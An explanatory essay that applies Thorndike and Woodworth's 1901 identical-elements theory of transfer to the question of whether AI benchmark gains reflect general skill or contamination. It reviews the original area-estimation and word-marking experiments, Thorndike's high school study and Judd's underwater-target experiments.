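# Thorndike's identical-elements theory as a test of whether AI benchmark gains show general skill or overlap with training items

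## What transfer of practice is, and why it bears on AI test scores

Researchers compare AI language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, by their scores on fixed sets of questions. When a model's score rises, training may have given it a general skill that is useful on many other problems, or the training material may have overlapped with the test. If the material overlapped, the higher score is poor evidence of how the model will do on other problems. Psychologists faced the same question when they asked whether practice at one task makes a person better at others, an effect they call transfer. In 1901, the American psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth concluded that transfer probably occurs only where two tasks share "identical elements".

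### Benchmarks, training and contamination

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, such as school arithmetic problems, programming exercises or science questions, that researchers use to score and compare AI models. In *Line Goes Up?*, a critique of benchmarking, Fodor (2025) points out that designers want to measure performance on tasks similar, but not identical, to those in the benchmark. A high score is therefore useful only to the extent that it predicts performance on those other tasks.

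A language model learns from text that developers split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The training program has the model predict each next token, then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right token slightly more probable. After a vast number of these steps, developers usually fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Many also use reinforcement learning, in which the program rewards the model's own attempts when they are correct. The prediction step does not distinguish learning a method of solving problems from memorizing one problem and its answer, because both make the next token easier to predict.

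Contamination is the presence of benchmark items, or close equivalents, in a model's training data. It can happen without any intent to cheat, because benchmarks sit on public websites, people copy and discuss them, and developers collect enormous amounts of text from the web. These collections have grown by a factor of thousands since 2020, according to *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026). Without a matching effort at filtering, we should expect more test items to end up in them.

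The standard defence is to hold test items out of the training data. A score on held-out items estimates how well the model does on problems of that sort that it has not seen. With trillions of training tokens, finding test items to remove requires an automated search. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the search used for a language model of the same name, whose training data is open to inspection. The developers' software first checks the training text at spaced intervals for matches with any benchmark they use, then examines the candidates thoroughly and computes a contamination score. They concentrated on the later part of training because earlier research suggested that models memorise most strongly near the end. Filters like this one catch copied wording far better than they catch semantic duplicates, which are training items that pose or solve the same problem as a test item in different words.

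### The vocabulary of transfer

Transfer is the effect that practicing one task has on performance in another. *Conducting Studies of Transfer of Learning* (Payne, 1982), a US Air Force guide to experiments with flight simulators, distinguishes positive transfer, where earlier learning helps, from negative transfer, where it interferes.

Near transfer is transfer to a task much like the practised one, and far transfer is transfer to a task that differs from it in content or setting. *Learning and Transfer*, a chapter from the National Academies, the US science advisory body, illustrates near transfer with two very similar school tasks and far transfer with the use of school subjects outside school. No agreed point separates the two, so a claim of far transfer means little unless someone states what changed between practice and test.

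Formal discipline is the older view that studying Latin or geometry strengthens general faculties such as attention and reasoning. *Cognitive Psychology and Situated Learning* quotes Thorndike's 1906 summary of the doctrine, in which any gain in a faculty "was a gain for the faculty as a whole". On this view, the content of an exercise hardly matters as long as it is demanding, much as lifting any heavy object builds the arm.

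Thorndike used "identical elements" to mean whatever two tasks share that lets practice on one help with the other. He argued that addition improves multiplication because multiplication is largely addition, and that Latin helps with French because many of the same facts apply to both. If Latin instead trained a general ability to reason, pupils who took it should improve more than other pupils on tests unrelated to Latin. *How Can Educators Teach Critical Thinking?*, an article from the American Federation of Teachers, describes how Thorndike compared high school students' standardized test scores in autumn and spring according to the courses they had taken in between. The Latin students showed no such advantage.

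A weakness of the theory is that Thorndike never made clear what counts as an element. The National Academies' *Transfer*, a chapter on training for job performance, warns that it is circular to observe transfer first and then infer which elements must have caused it. A claim about shared elements is therefore convincing only if it names them before the test results come in.

### The arithmetic of a gain

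Suppose a group practises for one test, then takes that test and two others. The twin test is newly written and matches the practised test in style and difficulty. The distant test covers another subject in another format. A control group takes all three tests at the same times without practising in between.

| Test | Before | After | Gain | Control group's gain | Net gain | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
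| Practised | 40 | 70 | 30 | 2 | 28 | – |
| Twin | 40 | 64 | 24 | 2 | 22 | 22/28 = 0.79 |
| Distant | 40 | 43 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1/28 = 0.04 |

The control group is needed because scores also rise for reasons unrelated to the practice. People are calmer the second time, and they know where to write the answers. Subtracting the control group's gain leaves the net gain from the practice. The transfer ratio is the net gain on another test divided by the net gain on the practised one. Here, about four fifths of the benefit carried over to the twin test and almost none to the distant test. For language models, the natural control is a second copy of the same model, given the same amount of training on unrelated material.

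Small differences in such a table may be due to chance. If each test has 100 questions, chance will move a score of 40 up or down by about five points or more roughly a third of the time, so a net gain of 1 can't be distinguished from no gain. Even the gap between 28 and 22 is too small to rely on without a longer test or many repeated runs.

Other formulas measure different things. The one in Payne's guide measures how much later training the practice saves. If pilots without simulator practice need 10 hours in the aircraft to reach a set standard, and pilots with it need 5, the percent transfer is (10 − 5)/10, or 50 percent. That figure is useful to someone paying for aircraft fuel, but it leaves out how much the pilots improved in the simulator, which is the denominator of the transfer ratio.

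*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar ratio for AI models, called the Transferability Index. It divides a model's average gain on other benchmarks by its average gain on mathematics benchmarks and multiplies the result by 100. Gains are measured against the original model before fine-tuning, with no control group. Each gain is calculated as a proportion of the starting score, so a rise from 10 to 20 counts five times as much as a rise from 50 to 60.

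A small gain in mathematics can make the index very large. One of their models earned an index of 741.5 for reasoning tests outside mathematics, but its mathematics average had risen only from 27.7 to 32.3, which made the denominator small. Nearly all of the numerator came from a single planning benchmark, where the score rose from 10.7 to 69.3. The model got worse on two of the three other tests in the group, so the index does not mean that it learned seven times as much about everything else as about mathematics. A ratio should always be reported with the gains it was computed from.

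All three tests in the worked example start at 40, so they have the same room to improve. Gains are harder to compare when starting scores differ, because a test that starts at 90 has only ten points left to gain. *The Generalization Spectrum* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) adjusts for this by dividing each gain by the room left above the starting score.

### Same items, same kind of item, general skill

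An AI model's benchmark score can rise because the model trained on the same items, because it trained on the same kind of item, or because it gained a skill that applies to many kinds. Experiments on people show that these three types of gain can differ greatly.

Logan and Klapp (1992), whose experiment the National Academies describe, had people check sums that mixed letters and numbers, such as whether A + 2 = D. The participants practised with ten letters for twelve sessions of nearly 500 trials each. At first they seemed to count forward through the alphabet, and each extra step added 486 milliseconds to their response time. By the twelfth session, each step added only 45. Then the experimenters swapped in ten new letters but kept the task otherwise the same, and the time per step rose most of the way back to its initial level. The participants had mostly memorised particular answers.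 The AI counterpart is a model that was trained on the benchmark's own questions and solutions and can reproduce them.

In a different case, a gain carried over to new items but was still narrow. Ericsson and colleagues (1980) worked for more than a year with a student who could at first remember about seven digits in a row and eventually remembered 70 or more. The student knew many running times and had learned to break a string of digits into times for famous races, so that 3591 became 3 minutes 59.1 seconds for a mile. The student had not simply memorised a list, because the method worked even when the digits changed from one string to the next. But it was useless for letters, and the National Academies report that the student could remember only about seven of them in a row.

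Fodor notes that a language model that has seen example problems from a benchmark, even without memorising any answers, can learn statistical regularities of the task and score higher with no improvement in general reasoning. These regularities might include the usual number of steps, the expected answer format, and the traps that question writers often set. Fodor compares this with coaching for IQ tests, which raises scores on the coached parts but makes the test a worse predictor of performance elsewhere.

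A general skill is one that raises scores on tests with different content and different formats. Thorndike's theory allows for such skills. If a person acquires the habit of checking every result before moving on, that habit is an element many tasks share, and practicing it should help with all of them. The dispute over a benchmark gain is therefore about how many other tasks would also benefit from what carried over from training to the test.

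### What new items leave open

Dividing up the 28 points in the worked example requires two strong assumptions, that the twin test is exactly as hard as the practised one and that the parts simply add up. Under these assumptions, 6 points depended on the particular items, because they disappeared when the items changed. Another 21 points carried over to the new items but not to the distant test, and the remaining point carried over to both.

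A lower score on a twin test's new items does not by itself prove that the model merely memorised the old ones. A fall of 6 points out of 28 leaves 22 that memory of the items cannot explain. Even a large fall can have more than one cause. Fodor cites a science benchmark on which GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, answered 65 percent of publicly available physics questions correctly but only 26 percent of freshly generated ones. Either contamination or harder questions could produce this gap, and the two figures alone don't show how much each contributed.

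The opposite mistake is to treat any gain that holds up on new items as general skill. A twin test deliberately uses the same format and methods as the old test, and its writers often followed the same instructions. A model could have learned any of these shared features from the old items. The student with the running times would have scored perfectly on a twin test with new digits, and only the test with letters showed how narrow the gain was. New items can rule out that a score rests entirely on remembered answers, but to rule out more, the test has to change the format or the method as well.

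A distant test may miss a real improvement because it is too hard or too crude. Some researchers therefore add a control benchmark, a second test of the same skill, close enough that a real gain in the skill should appear on it.

### An analogy to test

At least two of the AI studies closest to Thorndike's work are not continuations of it. Zhang and colleagues arrange their test problems by how much each still has in common with a practised problem, a plan Thorndike would have found familiar. But they relate it to human learning by analogy, and their main text never mentions him. Spiesberger and colleagues don't mention him in their main text either, and start instead from statistical learning theory, which requires a strict separation between training and test data. The resemblance between these studies and the 1901 work is an analogy that could fail.

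One result is some evidence against the identical-elements theory. Huan and colleagues trained two copies of the same model on the same mathematics questions. The first copy learned to imitate worked solutions from a larger model, while the second received a reward whenever its own final answer was right. The average mathematics score rose from 27.7 to 49.8 for the first copy and to 53.8 for the second. On four tests of conversation, common sense and following instructions, however, the first copy fell from 45.7 to 21.1, while the second rose to 53.2. The same training questions were followed by a loss on these tests for one copy and a gain for the other, so knowing which questions training and test share cannot be enough to predict how far a gain will spread. A defender of the theory could reasonably reply that the two copies practised different things, since one was copying another model's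 text and the other was refining its own. But that reply places the elements in whatever the model learned from the training data, rather than in the data itself, where researchers can search for them.

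## Thorndike and Woodworth's experiments of 1901

In the original theory, the shared elements were already things a learner acquires, such as an idea or a habit. In 1901, Thorndike and Woodworth published three papers under the title *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, in which they tried to measure how far practice at one task changes performance at others. They tested people on some tasks, trained them on a different one until they had clearly improved, and then repeated the first tests. They also suggested checking whether people who do well at one task tend to do well at another, but they relied mainly on before-and-after testing.

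Thorndike and Woodworth chose tests similar to the practised task because they wanted to know whether practice improves performance even on closely related tasks. They had already concluded from everyday observation and some preliminary experiments that practice in noticing words does not improve mental arithmetic, so they saw little to gain from studying transfer between very different tasks.

### Estimating areas

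Each subject first wrote down estimates of the areas, in square centimetres, of about 125 pieces of paper. Thirteen were rectangles of almost the same proportions, with areas from 20 to 90 sq. cm. Another 27 were triangles, circles and irregular figures in the same range of sizes. The subject could look at a card showing squares of 1, 25 and 100 sq. cm but could not lay the pieces against it. Nobody told the subject how accurate the estimates were.

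For practice, the subject guessed the areas of rectangles from 10 to 100 sq. cm with the same proportions as the 13 test rectangles. The practice rectangles came in shuffled order. After each guess, the subject looked up the real area and recorded the error. The subject retook the original test after one to two thousand guesses.

The table gives the average error of each of the six subjects, in square centimetres. The last column gives the error at the end of practice, on rectangles of the same sizes as the 13 in the test. A few of the figures for J. W. and W. are approximate.

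| Subject | Same shape, before | Same shape, after | Different shapes, before | Different shapes, after | End of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T. | 9.0 | 6.0 | 15.8 | 11.1 | 2.1 |
| Be. | 21.9 | 6.4 | 28.0 | 5.2 | 1.8 |
| Br. | 24.2 | 14.7 | 22.5 | 18.7 | 3.7 |
| J. W. | 7.7 | 8.6 | 12.7 | 21.0 | 1.5 |
| W. | 11.6 | 3.3 | 17.0 | 20.0 | 4.0 |
| E. B. | 9.8 | 4.1 | 10.5 | 7.9 | 0.4 |

Thorndike and Woodworth cared most about whether practice on rectangles helped as much with other shapes as with rectangles. For five of the six subjects it did not, though some of the five cases are weak. T.'s error fell to nearly the same share of its old level on both, 67 percent on the rectangles and 70 percent on the other shapes. J. W. got worse on both, and fits the pattern only because the error grew less on the rectangles.

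The subject Be. was an exception, with error falling to 29 percent of its old level on the rectangles and to 19 percent on the other shapes. Across all six subjects, the average error on different shapes fell by about a fifth, but Be. accounted for the whole gain. The other five subjects' average error on those shapes was 15.7 sq. cm both before and after practice, while their average error on rectangles fell from 12.5 to 7.3 sq. cm.

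Thorndike and Woodworth attributed Be.'s improvement to a habit of correcting first impressions. A person who sees the real area after every guess may notice that they consistently guess too low, and form the habit of adding something to their first impression. That habit is as useful for circles as for rectangles, and Thorndike and Woodworth counted it as an element that the two tasks shared.

Part of the gain also disappeared when the shape stayed the same. E. B. finished practice with an average error of 0.4, but the error was 4.1 on test rectangles of the same sizes and proportions. In the test, E. B. no longer saw the real area after each guess, and the rectangles were mixed with other shapes. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that estimating areas with constant correction is largely a separate ability from estimating them without it. Anyone judging by the practice records alone would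 have greatly overestimated E. B.'s accuracy on very similar rectangles.

These results are hard to turn into a transfer ratio because the gain in the practised task has no clear starting point. Errors dropped so quickly at first that the average error was higher over the first five guesses than over the first ten, and higher over the first ten than over the first twenty. Thorndike and Woodworth compared the first 100 guesses with the last 100, and suspected that this understated how much the subjects had learned.

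### The argument from neighbouring sizes

Thorndike and Woodworth then asked whether even estimating the areas of similar rectangles is a single ability. If it is, a person should be about as accurate at 41 sq. cm as at 42. Thorndike and Woodworth had 10 to 40 practice guesses at each size, so they could compare accuracy at each size with accuracy at the next.

Thorndike and Woodworth measured accuracy by squaring each error, averaging the squares and taking the square root, which gave large misses more weight. One person's error was 6.2 sq. cm for an area of 41 sq. cm and 3.1 for an area of 42, with ten guesses at each. Because ten guesses is a small number, they wanted to know how easily chance could produce such a gap.

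They first estimated how far each measured error might be from its true value by dividing the error by √(2n), where n is the number of guesses. The true value should lie within that distance of the measured one about 68 percent of the time. They gave the distance as 1.0 for the larger error and 0.7 for the smaller. They combined the two as √(1.0² + 0.7²), or about 1.2, and called this the probable difference. The actual difference between the errors was 3.1, which is 2.6 times as large.

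Chance alone should make the gap between neighbouring sizes exceed twice the probable difference about 46 times in 1,000, or roughly four times in 90 pairs. This person had seven such gaps in 90 pairs. The probability of seven or more by chance is 0.1209, about one in eight, and Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that the odds were 7 to 1 that at least some of the gaps reflected real differences in ability.

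The calculation has some flaws. With ten guesses, the formula gives 6.2/√20, which is 1.4, not the 1.0 that would fit twenty guesses. The probable difference then rises to about 1.55, and the gap between 41 and 42 is only twice that, right at the paper's cut-off. Without that gap, the probability of getting six or more large gaps by chance would be nearly one in four. Two of the seven large gaps, 65–66 and 66–67, also share the result at 66, so a single unusual result there could have produced both. Finally, the figure of one in eight is how often chance would produce so many large gaps, not the probability that chance produced these.

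Thorndike and Woodworth admitted that odds of 7 to 1 were "not very heavy" and relied on finding the same thing in other records. They examined six series in all. In one, the probability of so many large gaps by chance was 0.29, which is no evidence against chance. In three, it was about one in 400. In the last, 31 gaps exceeded twice the probable difference, and nine of them exceeded it 3.5 times. The probability of those nine alone was below one in a million. Overlapping pairs could weaken these figures too, but hardly enough to explain the last one.

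Subjects could also have produced the gaps by favouring certain numbers, because a person who says "64" too often will be right about 64 more often. Thorndike and Woodworth counted the guesses and found that subjects did not guess the sizes they judged best more often than the neighbouring ones.

Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that the abilities to judge nearly equal sizes are, "sometimes at least, largely separate and independent". They considered "estimating areas" a name for a large group of abilities, any one of which might improve without the others.

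The evidence shows only that accuracy was uneven, so the subjects had probably learned some sizes better than others. They could still have gained a shared skill. A person might develop a good general sense of a square centimetre, which helps at every size, and also remember a few rectangles especially well. Because the subjects practised every size, we cannot tell from the records how much practice at 41 square centimetres helped at 42. The experimenters would have had to leave some sizes out of practice and test those separately, as AI developers do with test items.

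### Lengths, weights and larger areas

In the second of the three papers, Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) used tests that were less similar to the practised task. Four people practised on the rectangles of 10 to 100 sq. cm and took tests on triangles, larger rectangles and larger areas of various shapes. They did not improve as much on any of these tests as on the practised task, and their gains generally shrank as the sizes and shapes became less like those they had practised on. Areas of 240 sq. cm and over were an exception that Thorndike and Woodworth did not think chance could explain, and they offered no other explanation.

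Individual results varied widely. Two subjects, T. and W., practised estimating the areas of rectangles in square inches. By the end of practice, T.'s total error had fallen to 39 percent of its starting level and W.'s to 28 percent. On triangles, T.'s average error fell from 0.68 to 0.30 square inches after this practice, while W.'s rose from 0.11 to 0.26. T. and W. also practised judging weights of 40 to 120 grams, and then judged eight household objects of similar weight, including a cup and a pack of cards. W. improved far more on these objects, from an average error of 47 grams to 18, while T. improved only from 22.6 to 19.9.

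Because of this irregularity, Thorndike and Woodworth saw no reason to believe in what they called "some mysterious discipline". Everyone trained in the same way, so if the training had strengthened a general power of discrimination or attention, the benefit should have appeared widely and fairly evenly. However, small tests produce irregular results anyway, and eight objects are too few to show whether T. really gained less than W. Thorndike and Woodworth did not calculate how reliable these figures were, because they thought the labour would be enormous, and they claimed to have found only general tendencies.

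Two other cases give better evidence of what carried over. In one, N. was unfamiliar with metric units and at first knew only the length of a centimetre. On four small test areas, N.'s average error was 22.7 sq. cm. N. then looked for two minutes at sample areas of 1, 10, 50 and 100 sq. cm, and the error fell to 8.8. Twenty-eight rounds of practice on rectangles reduced it only to 6.0. Most of the improvement came from learning what a square centimetre looks like, which helps with any shape. Thorndike and Woodworth noted that four areas are a very small test.

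C. practised estimating the length of lines of 6 to 12 inches. On lines of 15 to 24 inches, C.'s errors added up to 31 inches before practice, all of them underestimates, and 9 inches afterwards. C., like Be., therefore seems to have learned to correct a bias, although Thorndike and Woodworth did not discuss the case in those terms.

### Marking words

For the third paper, Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) used a task closer to schoolwork. Five people practised marking every word that contained both e and s on a printed page. Before and after this practice, they marked words containing other pairs of letters, such as i and t or s and p. They also looked for misspelled words on a page with a hundred of them, and for the letter A among 500 capitals in random order.

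The five subjects became faster and more accurate at the practised task, but neither improvement carried over in full to other tasks. Speed carried over more often than accuracy. Thorndike and Woodworth suggested that practice had formed habits of moving and resting the eyes that are useful for searching any page. Accuracy improved most clearly on pages of the same style, for two pairs of letters. The share of words marked correctly rose to 119 percent of its earlier level for s and p, and to 113 percent for e and r. Each pair contains a letter that the subjects had practised looking for.

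This experiment did include some untrained people, eight of whom took three of the tests twice with no practice in between. They needed 5, 9 and 14 percent less time on the second attempt but missed more words on every test (20 instead of 14, 10 instead of 8, and 48 instead of 36). Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that merely repeating the tests had produced no demonstrable improvement.

Most of the other word-marking experiments had a single subject each. T. practiced marking verbs for 90 minutes, taking 417 seconds with 10 errors on the first ten pages and 341 seconds with 1 error on the last ten. On other parts of speech, T. took 412 seconds with 15 errors before the practice and 398 seconds with 4 errors after it. On pairs of letters, T. took 638 seconds with 8 errors before and 610 seconds with 9 errors after. T.'s times on these two tests fell by 3 and 4 percent, less than the eight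 untrained people improved by taking a test twice, although the tests were not all the same.

T. became more accurate on other parts of speech, which looks like transfer between similar tasks, but W. became much less accurate. After about 250 minutes of practice on verbs, W. had cut the time on them from 617 seconds to 431 and halved the errors. On other parts of speech, W.'s errors rose from 15 to 50, while the total time hardly changed.

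Some gains in speed may have come from haste. After practice on French verbs and on words with a and t, one subject, E. T., marked other letter pairs in 516 seconds instead of 778 but made 33 errors instead of 7. Thorndike and Woodworth could not say how many seconds an error should count for, so they could not tell whether such a person had improved.

Thorndike and Woodworth ruled out that the tests were too hard to improve on, since subjects improved readily when they practised tasks of this kind directly. In about 22 minutes of marking words with a and d, the subject W. went from 51 errors in the first four pages to 13 in the last four, at the same speed. So when practice on one pair of letters didn't help with another, the likely reason was that little had carried over.

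### Few subjects and a missing control group

The area experiment had six subjects, and many of the later results rest on one or two subjects. The two who appear most often, T. and W., share their initials with Thorndike and Woodworth. If they were the experimenters, they knew what the experiments were meant to test. Thorndike and Woodworth called their experiments "rough" and warned readers not to take individual records too seriously.

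Nobody took the area test twice without practising in between. If the first attempt was useful practice, the table overstates transfer, and Thorndike and Woodworth's case for narrow transfer becomes stronger. If people instead became careless on the second attempt, as the eight untrained readers apparently did in the word-marking tests, the table understates transfer. J. W.'s error on different shapes rose from 12.7 to 21.0, and without untrained subjects it is impossible to tell whether practice on rectangles did harm or J. W. was just less careful that day.

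The comparison between same and different shapes is less affected by this problem, because each person judged both in the same test. Tiredness or boredom should influence the two about equally. This comparison is the best evidence in the first paper, but it comes from six people, one of whom showed the opposite result and another almost no difference.

Thorndike and Woodworth also stated a limit that testing more subjects would not have removed. They measured ability at a single test, and "not the ability to improve". Practice judging rectangles might leave a person no better at judging circles at first, but able to learn to judge them in half the time. The 1901 tests would have shown no transfer in that case, while Payne's percent transfer, which counts the training saved, would have shown some. A benchmark score has the same limit, because it measures what a model can do after training,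 not whether that training would let it learn a related task from fewer examples.

### What counted as an element

Thorndike and Woodworth stated their famous conclusion cautiously. They wrote that their evidence "seems to make it likely" that practice on one task carries over to another only where the two tasks have identical elements. In the third paper, they wrote that "general tendencies are all that we pretend to demonstrate".

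Thorndike and Woodworth also made bolder claims. They called "attention to words" and "accurate discrimination of lengths" mythological, and they inferred that even the slightest change in the material has some effect and that beyond some point practice stops helping altogether. Their results suggest that gains usually shrink as tasks become less alike, but a few tests on a few people cannot establish that even the smallest change matters. The gains on areas above 240 sq. cm also show that the decline was not always smooth.

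Thorndike and Woodworth's examples of identical elements are mostly mental. One was a remembered standard of size, which lets a person who has learned what a 49 sq. cm rectangle looks like judge that a triangle is about as big. Another was the habit of correcting one's own bias, as subject Be did. A third was a change of method. After practice, subjects stopped looking at the squares on the card and relied on their own standards. In the word-marking experiment, some elements were visible features of the page. The elements there included looking for the letter s, the width of the printed column and similar distractions.

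Thorndike stated the theory more firmly in his 1903 textbook *Educational Psychology*. He argued that improving one mental function changes another only to the extent that the two share identical elements and those elements have changed. He defined identical elements as mental processes that involve the same activity of brain cells. He listed ideas about aims and methods, general principles, and simple facts about length, colour and number among the elements that matter most in education.

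A theory that counts general principles as elements allows fairly broad transfer, but not the all-purpose faculties of formal discipline. Nobody in 1903 could compare the activity of brain cells in two tasks. Thorndike conceded that it was often impossible to say exactly which features were identical, though he thought an approximate answer was usually easy in practical cases. This uncertainty left the theory open to the charge of circularity.

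Later educational psychologists sorted identical elements into identities of substance and identities of procedure. Geography and history share substance because both use maps, and French and German share a procedure because students of both look up words in a dictionary. A habit of sticking to a task for an hour could also count as an identical element, and it would help with almost any kind of study.

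Other readers took the theory much more narrowly. *Cognitive Psychology and Situated Learning* recounts that critics came to see it as a hallmark of behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained learning through links between situations and responses. The chapter contrasts deep understanding with connections prompted by "superficial identical elements". It also overstates one result from 1901 by reporting no transfer from estimating rectangles to estimating triangles. Four of the six subjects in the first paper made smaller errors on the different shapes after practice, and the subject T. later cut the error on triangles by more than half.

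A reexamination in *Educational Psychologist* disputes the narrow reading of the 1901 work. It presents the theory as a reaction against formal discipline in teaching, not an attempt to bring positivism (roughly, the demand that science keep to what it can observe) into research on transfer. On this interpretation, Thorndike and Woodworth saw transfer as a highly cognitive process that depends on context, and were closer than most readers have recognised to the Gestalt psychologists, who held that people learn by grasping how the parts of a problem are related.

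The original papers largely support the reexamination, since a person who thinks "I tend to guess too low" is not responding to the outline of a piece of paper. But the narrow reading also has some basis. Thorndike and Woodworth described the mind as "a machine for making particular reactions to particular situations", and Woodworth (1952), in *Edward Lee Thorndike*, later described Thorndike's view of learning as the forming of connections between stimuli and responses. These descriptions make it easy to treat the elements as features of the stimulus, but the 1901 papers do not limit them in this way, because their connections can include ideas and habits of judgement.

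Under the broader reading of "identical elements," an AI model's benchmark score can improve because its training data and the test share an element such as a way of estimating. Searching the training data for the test's wording would not find this overlap.

### From the laboratory to the high school

Estimating the area of paper rectangles is very different from studying Latin, and in 1901 Thorndike and Woodworth themselves called for direct measurements of the effects of school subjects. Woodworth notes that Thorndike did not base his case against formal discipline on the laboratory experiments alone. In 1924 Thorndike published a study of some 8,500 high school pupils. He used the change in their intelligence test scores over a school year to estimate how much each group of subjects had added to the scores. A second study, published in 1927, added about 5,000 pupils. The estimates, in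 test points, were as follows.

| Subjects | 1922–23 | 1925–26 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra, geometry, trigonometry | 2.33 | 3.64 | 2.99 |
| Civics, economics, psychology, sociology | 0.27 | 5.50 | 2.89 |
| Chemistry, physics, general science | 2.64 | 2.77 | 2.71 |
| Arithmetic, bookkeeping | 2.92 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Physical training | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Latin, French | 1.64 | −0.07 | 0.79 |
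| Cooking, sewing, stenography | −0.47 | 0.19 | −0.14 |
| Biology, agriculture and related subjects | −0.90 | 0.60 | −0.15 |
| Dramatic art | −0.29 | −0.67 | −0.48 |

On average, Latin and French did no better than physical training. The differences between subjects are small and not very stable. The estimate for civics and the other social studies rose by more than five points from one study to the next, while the highest and lowest averages are only about three and a half points apart. Mathematics did well in both studies, so its advantage is harder to attribute to chance.

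Thorndike found that the pupils' existing ability mattered far more than their choice of subjects. Those who scored highest at the start gained the most during the year, whatever they studied. He remarked that a psychologist from Mars who had never heard of mental discipline might dismiss the choice of studies as unimportant. In a passage that Woodworth quotes, Thorndike explained Latin's reputation for training the mind. Able pupils used to take Greek and Latin, and so "these studies seemed to make good thinkers". If they had all taken physical education and dramatic art instead, those subjects would have seemed just as effective.

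These pupils were not randomly assigned to their courses, so the comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment. But if abler pupils still tended to choose Latin, the bias should have made Latin look better than it was, yet Latin showed no clear advantage. The same bias can distort comparisons of AI models. If a developer adds mathematics problems to the training of its strongest model, and that model then scores well on everything, people may credit the mathematics for scores that are due to the model's existing ability.

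According to *Big Chief's GG*, a Time magazine article about Thorndike, his findings hastened the removal of Latin and Greek from the school curriculum. The laboratory results alone would have been weak evidence for removing them, since the experiments did not involve studying a language. The high school studies are more relevant, but they measured gains on intelligence tests, not everything a pupil might get from Latin.

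A believer in formal discipline could take the good results for mathematics as evidence that algebra and geometry strengthen reasoning. A follower of Thorndike would first ask what was in the tests. Intelligence tests of the period often included arithmetic problems, which pupils who had spent the year on algebra or bookkeeping would have practiced directly. Separate scores for the numerical and verbal questions would help to decide between these explanations, because only a general gain in reasoning should raise both.

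## Far transfer in people: underwater darts and memory training

Thorndike's high school studies compared whole subjects, so they could not show whether teaching pupils a general principle would help them with problems they had not practised. The American psychologist Charles Judd believed it would. In 1908 he described an experiment in which boys threw darts at an underwater target, and later writers have often cited it against the identical-elements theory. A century later, other researchers reported that a memory exercise had raised scores on reasoning tests that look nothing like the exercise.

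### Judd's underwater target

Water bends light, an effect called refraction, so an underwater object is not where it appears to be, and anyone who aims at what they see will miss. Judd and his colleague Scholckow used teachers' opinions of brightness to match two groups of fifth- and sixth-grade boys. They explained refraction to only one group, then had both groups throw a small dart at a target under 12 inches of water.

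At first both groups did about equally well. Judd explained that every boy had to learn to handle the dart, and that theory could not replace practice. Then the experimenters reduced the water to four inches. The untaught boys were, in Judd's words, "very much confused" and kept making large errors, while the boys who knew the theory adjusted quickly. According to *Cognitive Psychology and Situated Learning*, Judd concluded that abstract principles matter for transfer, not identical elements.

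Judd did not report the number of boys, the apparatus, the wording of the explanation, or any scores, so readers cannot tell how large the difference between the groups was or whether chance could explain it. The experiment still became famous, and Bransford and Schwartz (1999), in *Rethinking Transfer*, describe Judd's studies as classics that demonstrated the value of learning with understanding.

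### The repetition with an air gun

Gordon Hendrickson and William Schroeder published a fuller version in 1941, *Transfer of Training in Learning to Hit a Submerged Target*. They began with darts and a bathtub, but the darts tended to bounce off the water, and the boys missed a target seven inches across on 1,520 of 3,400 throws from eight feet. Hendrickson and Schroeder switched to an air gun because boys using one missed only 4 times in 420, at a target half that size and from nearly twice the distance.

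Ninety eighth-grade boys, in three groups of 30 with similar ages and intelligence scores, shot at a target under six inches of water and then under two inches. The experimenters counted how many shots each boy took to begin a run of three hits in or next to the bull's-eye. One group received no explanation. Another read a short account of refraction, with a diagram of a rock in a lake. The third group read the same account with one added sentence: the deeper the lake is, the farther the rock is from where it appears to be.

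| Explanation | Shots needed at 6 inches | Shots needed at 2 inches | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.10 | 6.03 | 3.07 |
| Refraction | 8.50 | 5.37 | 3.13 |
| Refraction and the effect of depth | 7.73 | 4.63 | 3.10 |

Hendrickson and Schroeder concluded that knowing the theory helps transfer, as Judd had said, but that it also helps with the first problem. Their figures support the claim about transfer only weakly. All three groups improved by about 3.1 shots when the depth changed. The boys with the fullest explanation needed 1.37 fewer shots than the untaught boys at six inches and 1.40 fewer at two. They seem to have kept their initial advantage rather than carried more over from one depth to the other. They improved most in percentage terms only because 3.1 shots is a larger share of their initial 7.73 than of the untaught boys' 9.10.

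Chance could also explain most of the differences. The gap of 1.40 shots at two inches is 2.34 times its standard error (the typical size of a gap that chance alone would produce). A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in fifty. In each of the other five comparisons between groups, the gap was less than 1.5 times its standard error.

The improvement of 3.1 shots may not be transfer at all, because the later problem was easier. At a depth of two inches the target appeared 1.04 inches from its true position, compared with 3.11 inches at the greater depth. Hendrickson and Schroeder needed another group that shot only at two inches, so that they could compare it with the others and see how many shots the earlier practice had saved.

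Hendrickson and Schroeder's untaught boys, unlike Judd's, coped well with the change of depth. The researchers suggested several possible reasons, including chance, the boys' greater age and the use of a gun. With the gun, the boys had little physical skill to learn and mainly had to work out where to aim. A typical boy missed for a while and then suddenly understood, often saying something like "I see the catch".

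### Whether a principle is an element

If elements are features of the task, such as the dart and the tank, both of Judd's groups practised with the same elements and should have adapted equally well to the new depth. A real difference between them would count against that version of the theory. But by 1903 Thorndike had already listed general principles among the elements. In this broader version, the taught boys had one more useful element, the rule that the target's apparent position depends on the depth of the water.

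Peter Sandiford, an educational psychologist in Toronto, reconciled the two theories in 1928 by suggesting that the shared element in Judd's generalizations might be a habit of language. A mathematics teacher, for example, can train pupils to ask themselves whether a problem is new and, if so, how to turn it into a familiar one. Judd also rejected formal discipline, the idea that subjects such as Latin or mathematics train general powers of reasoning, but he thought it just as wrong to say that all training is particular.

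The broad version can still be criticized as circular. If the taught boys had done no better, a defender could have replied that the principle was not an element of throwing darts. Niels Taatgen later tried to avoid this problem by breaking dissimilar tasks into very small mental steps that they share.

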